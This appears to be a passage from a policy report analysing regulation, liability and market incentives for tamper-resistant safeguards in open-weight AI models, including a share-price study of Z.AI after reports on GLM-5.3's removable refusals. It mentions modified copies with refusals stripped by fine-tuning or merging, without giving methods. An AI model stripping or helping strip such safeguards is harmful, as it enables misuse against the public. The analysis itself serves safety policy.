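Legislators who want to spare open-weight developers could regulate deployers instead. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make products less safe. In their theoretical model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model, a specialist company adapts it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either company or for both.

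A simple example shows how a weak standard can reduce safety. Suppose the product's revenue equals its level of safety, the companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a standard, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.45. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.225, the specialist still makes a small profit, and safety falls to 0.45. A standard of 0.6 would increase safety, because the specialist would lose money reaching it alone and the developer would have to contribute.

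These numbers are invented, and the full model also includes performance and bargaining between the companies over their shares. In that model, a weak standard for specialists alone can reduce safety, while a suitable standard for both companies can increase safety and make both better off.

Tsoy's model does not produce the same effect, probably because a provider in that model earns lower fees if it pushes safety work onto its customers. If the companies in the example split what was left after the specialist's safety costs, the developer would add 0.25 and the product would reach 0.75. A standard of 0.7 would then change nothing, because ending its contribution would cut the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.105.

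A standard for deployers is less likely to backfire when a developer gives its weights away and receives nothing from deployers, because that developer has little safety spending to withdraw. The risk is more relevant to developers that share revenue with the companies hosting their models. No standard for deployers would affect a criminal who runs a modified copy privately.

### Rewarding openness itself

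The EU's exemption raises the opposite question of whether a legal advantage for open models persuades developers to publish their weights. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) represents openness as a number from 0 to 1. A regulator sets a threshold, θ, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty, p, which can also stand for the cost of complying with rules that exempt open models. The developer weighs this penalty against the revenue it would lose by opening the model.

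The developer keeps its model fully closed if the penalty is below

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, α₀ is the model's performance before a specialist improves it, α₁ is its performance afterwards, ε is the reputational gain from openness and c is the cost of running the model. Suppose both performance levels are 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. If the threshold is 0.5, the penalty must reach 0.67, on a scale where the model's total revenue is 1, before the developer opens the model. If the penalty is lower, the company keeps the model closed and pays it. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the company may withdraw the model.

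The penalty needed to push a developer toward open release rises with the model's performance, so a modest legal advantage for open models has the most influence on weaker ones. The EU exempts open-source developers only from some documentation and from appointing a representative, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It probably matters little to a company with a leading model, so it may encourage open releases mainly among models that can do less damage.

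Qiu and colleagues do not model safety risks, though they acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider them. In their model, a release can be equally open whether its refusals last or anyone can remove them. A legislator could grant the exemption only to open models that pass a tampering evaluation, which would give developers a reason to harden their weights as well as publish them.

### Which rules could close the weights

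A rule that covers modified copies could lead a developer to make its weights more tamper-resistant or to stop releasing them, depending on how the rule measures compliance.

| Rule | Does the original developer answer for modified copies? | Easiest way to comply or avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| EU open-source exemption | No | Publish under a qualifying licence |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable models | Show that the model is not dangerous even without safeguards, or withhold the weights |
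| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, up to a limit on fine-tuning | Withhold the weights of dangerous models |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only as far as the developer's own framework covers them | Publish a framework and follow it |
| *Robinson* | Usually not | Show that the modifier removed the safeguard |
| *Liriano* | Possibly | Warn users |

Developers can satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the duty to warn by producing documents, so these rules are unlikely to make anyone close their weights, but they also do little for tamper resistance. SB 1047, the Code and a broad rule of manufacturer liability could do more for safeguards, but could also push developers towards closed models.

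In the worked example, the form of the rule affects whether the developer publishes. With the original numbers, full blame led it to keep its weights closed. If a law instead requires tamper resistance of 0.36 and leaves the developer's share of blame at a tenth, the developer's payoff from publishing falls from 18.5 to about 12. That is still high enough for it to publish, now with the safeguard. It would publish under any requirement up to about 0.61.

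Such a standard would not compensate victims of the remaining harm. It would also require regulators to measure tamper resistance reliably and would work only where developers know how to meet it. If building tamper resistance cost ten times as much, the highest standard the developer would accept would fall to about 0.19. Developers could plausibly keep releasing open models if they were required to filter biological threats out of pretraining data, but a requirement to filter out hacking skills would probably force them to choose between a less useful model and a closed one.

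## Whether investors and customers penalise removable safeguards

A developer could lose money over what modified copies of its model do, even if the law rarely makes it pay. Investors might sell its shares when a tester shows how easily its refusals can be removed, or customners might move to a rival whose safeguards last. Either reaction would raise the developer's share of blame in the worked example without any new statute. Z.AI is the best company to check for such a reaction, because its shares trade in Hong Kong and two prominent reports on GLM-5.3 appeared less than two weeks apart.

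### What developers tell their investors

MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, warned investors before its Hong Kong listing that misuse by its users or others could damage its reputation, expose it to legal claims, and lead the authorities to make it withdraw some functions. It also admitted that, even with user agreements, "we cannot control our users' usage of our foundation models".

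The warning covers all three kinds of loss that could make a developer care about modified copies, but its examples are of people generating illegal or offensive content with MiniMax's products and posting it online. It does not mention anyone removing the safeguards from published weights.

The largest misuse claim MiniMax described also concerned a service it runs itself. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company over Hailuo AI, its video generator, for producing images of their characters. MiniMax put the worst case at a court order plus $75 million, which is more than its revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of that year. A threat of that size is a strong reason to control what a hosted service produces, but not to make downloadable weights harder to alter.

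In its 2025 results for investors, Z.AI, then listed as Knowledge Atlas, defined commercial value as the upper bound of a model's intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. Someone who runs a modified copy on a private machine uses no tokens on Z.AI's service, so the copy doesn't change the company's value under this formula. The lack of a safety term doesn't prove that Z.AI ignores safety, because the formula is a sales pitch and not a list of risks, but it indicates what the company thinks its investors are paying for.

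### Most of the fall came before the reports

Z.AI's shares began trading on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20. They jumped in mid-June when the company released GLM-5.2 openly (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*) and peaked at HK$2,980 later that month. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether investors had recognised a real advance or whether the rally was speculation in a stock with few shares available to trade. Modest buying or selling can move the price of such a stock a long way.

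Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, a Bloomberg report, put Z.ai's value at $137 billion at its peak and roughly $80 billion by 14 August. VietTimes' *Vì sao cổ phiếu công ty AI thuộc nhóm “Lục Tiểu Hổ”* put it at about HK$300 billion, or $38 billion, by 25 September. Because the loss was so large and coincided with criticism of GLM-5.3, it could easily look like a penalty for poor safeguards.

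The dates do not support that reading. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) gives a closing price of HK$740 on 17 September, the day CAISI published its assessment in the United States. By then the shares had lost 75% of their peak value. About 95% of the fall between the June peak and 25 September came before investors in Hong Kong could react to CAISI, and the whole fall came before Anthropic's report.

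The shares first fell steeply within weeks of the peak. VietTimes reports that they dropped below HK$1,000 at one point in mid-July, about a month before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, and then recovered to above HK$1,200. They fell steeply again in the first half of September. etnet's *恒指全日跌幅擴大至250點收報24667* reports that they fell for 11 sessions in a row, by 43.1% in total, to HK$680 on 15 September. The wider market does not explain the September fall, since the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, lost only 7.9% over the whole month, according to the financial site JRJ.

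Z.AI's shares began their losing streak soon after the company published GLM-5.3's weights and others began circulating modified copies. Investors may have been reacting to those copies, but financial reporters gave other reasons. Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) attributes a 9.1% drop on 14 September to the company's plan to sell new shares and convertible bonds, which would dilute existing holdings. VietTimes points to price cuts by competitors, but these started with DeepSeek on 10 September, more than a week into the streak, so they can't explain how it began.

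The same fundraising is evidence against a penalty. At least six investors agreed to buy new shares at HK$714, about 10% below the previous close, and others bought bonds that paid no interest. Together they provided about $5 billion, roughly two weeks after modified copies of GLM-5.3 became available. Some may not have known about the copies, but they could have found them by checking.

### The trading days after each report

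The usual way to look for investors' reaction to news is to compare the change in a company's share price with the change in an index on the next trading day. If the shares fall much further than the index, investors probably disliked the news. The table includes MiniMax because its business is more like Z.AI's than the businesses of most companies in the index. The figures come from Yicai Global, Yicai's *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.44% MINIMAX涨超7%* (2026), the technology news site TMTPost, The Standard's *Hang Seng Index closes below 25,000 points, Alibaba down 4pc* (2026) and Leung's *Biopharma shares drive HSI up 86 points at market close* (2026).

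| Trading day | Latest news | Z.AI | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Z.AI raises its revenue forecast | +2.8% | Over +7% | −0.3% |
| 18 September | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 | Over +5% | Nearly +19% | +2.2% |
| 23 September | Report that Beijing is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot | −12.4% | About −4% | −1.3% |
| 30 September | Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 | +4.3% | +3.7% | +0.1% |

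Z.AI's shares rose by more than the index after both reports, but on 18 September MiniMax gained more than three times as much as Z.AI. Z.AI's gain after CAISI's assessment didn't last. The closing prices and percentage changes reported by etnet and The Standard imply a price of about HK$742 on 22 September, almost exactly the same as on the 17th, while the index had gained about 3%.

None of these differences is large compared with the usual movement of Z.AI's shares. Across nine September sessions for which the press gave the daily change, the shares typically moved up or down by about 5%. A 2% penalty couldn't be distinguished from movements of that size, but it could still be expensive. If Z.AI had sold its new shares in September at a price 2% lower, it would have raised HK$314 million less, or about $40 million. The whole computing contract behind *Deep Ignorance* was worth $476,000.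 Filtering the data for a model as large as GLM-5.3 would cost more than it did for the small models in that paper, but the share price movements don't rule out a penalty big enough to justify the expense.

The two reports are also imperfect tests of how investors view removable safeguards. CAISI mainly measured what GLM-5.3 can do, and investors may have welcomed the finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Yicai Global reports that Z.AI's business of building its models into companies' workflows had taken over 1 billion yuan (about $149 million) in orders since GLM-5.3's launch, with cybersecurity as the main use. Anthropic measured how easily the refusals could be removed, but by then several developers had been offering modified copies for weeks, so investors may already have taken them into account.

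Z.AI's shares fell much further in the autumn. *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, gives a closing price of HK$379.20 on 1 December, about half the price on the day of CAISI's assessment. The Standard's *Hong Kong shares retreat at market close, MiniMax, Z.AI rally* puts the Hang Seng Tech Index at 3,469 at around the same time, about a fifth below its September level. Z.AI therefore did considerably worse than the index over ten weeks, but too much else happened in that period to attribute the difference to any one event. Investors were also selling other newly listed AI companies in early December.

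### Fear of government action

Z.AI's shares had the largest fall in the table, dropping 11 percentage points more than the index after a report that Beijing had opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. Z.AI was not under investigation. The Standard attributes the fall to fear that Chinese AI companies would face closer scrutiny amid a growing debate over AI safety. Competition may also have contributed, since VietTimes reports that Xiaomi, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced cheaper models the day before.

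If The Standard is right, investors respond to safety concerns that might lead a government to restrict the business. But the investigation was about data security, and nobody had accused the company that took the loss. Like the threat of a ban on open weights, such a sell-off hurts careful and careless developers alike. Investors could distinguish between developers only if they knew how their safeguards differed.

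Two banks' views of Z.AI, summarised by etnet in mid-September, focused on matters other than removable safeguards. Morgan Stanley kept its buy recommendation and HK$1,800 target price, and thought the main issue was how quickly new computing capacity and partnerships would turn into revenue and lasting profit margins. Daiwa cut its target from HK$1,750 to HK$1,500 because of instability in the industry and doubts about its long-term economics. Both views came before Anthropic's report but after modified copies had become available.

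### What business customers need from a model

Microsoft and Nvidia, which both build products around open-weight models, published joint guidance on managing the models' risks in October 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains that organisations running these models themselves may have to supply controls that a closed model's provider would handle. The two companies recommend filtering inputs, moderating outputs, restricting access, limiting request rates and keeping humans in charge. Because these controls are separate from the model, a business can update them without waiting for the original developer to retrain it.

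They also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it less capable. Their remedy is to "establish provenance before behavior". The developer attaches a cryptographic signature to the model file, and the customer uses it to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If there is no signature, the customer should record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk.

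A business can avoid tampered models by checking signatures, without needing a model that resists tampering. Its employees and customers can send prompts but don't normally have access to the weights, so good default refusals protect it from embarrassment and complaints. A service such as Gray Swan's tracker can help it choose a model that has them. If a stranger removes the refusals from another copy of the model, the company's own copy doesn't change.

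A business might still suffer if criminals attacked it using a modified copy of an open-weight model, but buying a better-protected model for its own use would not help. Suppose a bank expects to lose $1 million a year to attackers using modified copies of a popular model, and tamper resistance in that model would cut the loss by a tenth. The bank would save $100,000 a year whichever model it used itself. If its custom had a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading the developer to add the protection, insisting on it would be worth only about $100 a year to the bank. Other potential victims are in the same position, so together they could have a strong interest in tamper resistance even though none of them demands it as a customer.

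Businesses that fine-tune a model have more to gain from durable safeguards, and might pay for refusals that survive ordinary customisation. Other customers want models that refuse less, as the market for such models shows. Neither group has much reason to pay for a model that withstands a determined attacker.

Developers' reports about their customers are consistent with this. MiniMax told investors that business clients increasingly want models that work with their own data, cost less, respond faster, protect privacy and carry out tasks with less supervision. It mentions security as a way to meet clients' regulatory obligations and internal controls. Z.AI told investors that 100 security companies had connected its GLM models to their products, according to etnet. Less than a week after Anthropic's report, Eastmoney's *智谱股价涨超5% GLM-5.3海外走红* (2026) linked a rise of more than 5% in Z.AI's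 shares to foreign adoption, including by the coding tool Cursor, which had decided to offer GLM-5.3. Removable safeguards evidently did not deter Cursor, though one customer's decision cannot show whether others stayed away.

Z.AI's newest source of income could give a few customers more influence. Yicai Global reports that the company has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several large cloud providers in China and abroad, and expected to start recording the income in October. Z.AI will then earn money when another company hosts its model, and in Tsoy's theory this kind of payment rewards a careful provider. But a cloud provider that keeps the weights on its own servers, like any other host, will care about tamper resistance mainly if it lets customers fine-tune the model or worries about its reputation for distributing the weights.

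### Insurers and large buyers

An insurer that covered a thousand banks like the one in the example would save up to $100 million a year in claims if that popular model were tamper-resistant. But its customers are the banks, not the model's developer, and making each bank choose a better-protected model would not stop criminals from using a different one. The insurer would have to press the developer directly or support regulation. An insurer that covered the developer's own liability would charge more for removable safeguards only if courts made developers pay for harm from modified copies, which they usually would not do under a rule like *Robinson*.

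Governments are better placed than investors or private customers to penalise removable safeguards, because they buy many AI systems and bear much of the cost when someone uses one to attack hospitals or power grids. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that had not published a tampering evaluation, even if it planned to run the model only on its own servers. That would reward developers for tamper resistance without requiring them to predict how a court might divide the blame.

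We can't tell from the Microsoft and Nvidia guidance or Z.AI's share price whether any insurer or government buyer already asks for such evidence. A contract or insurance application that asked for it would be a much clearer sign of a financial penalty than a fall in a developer's share price, because it would put a price on tamper resistance alone.
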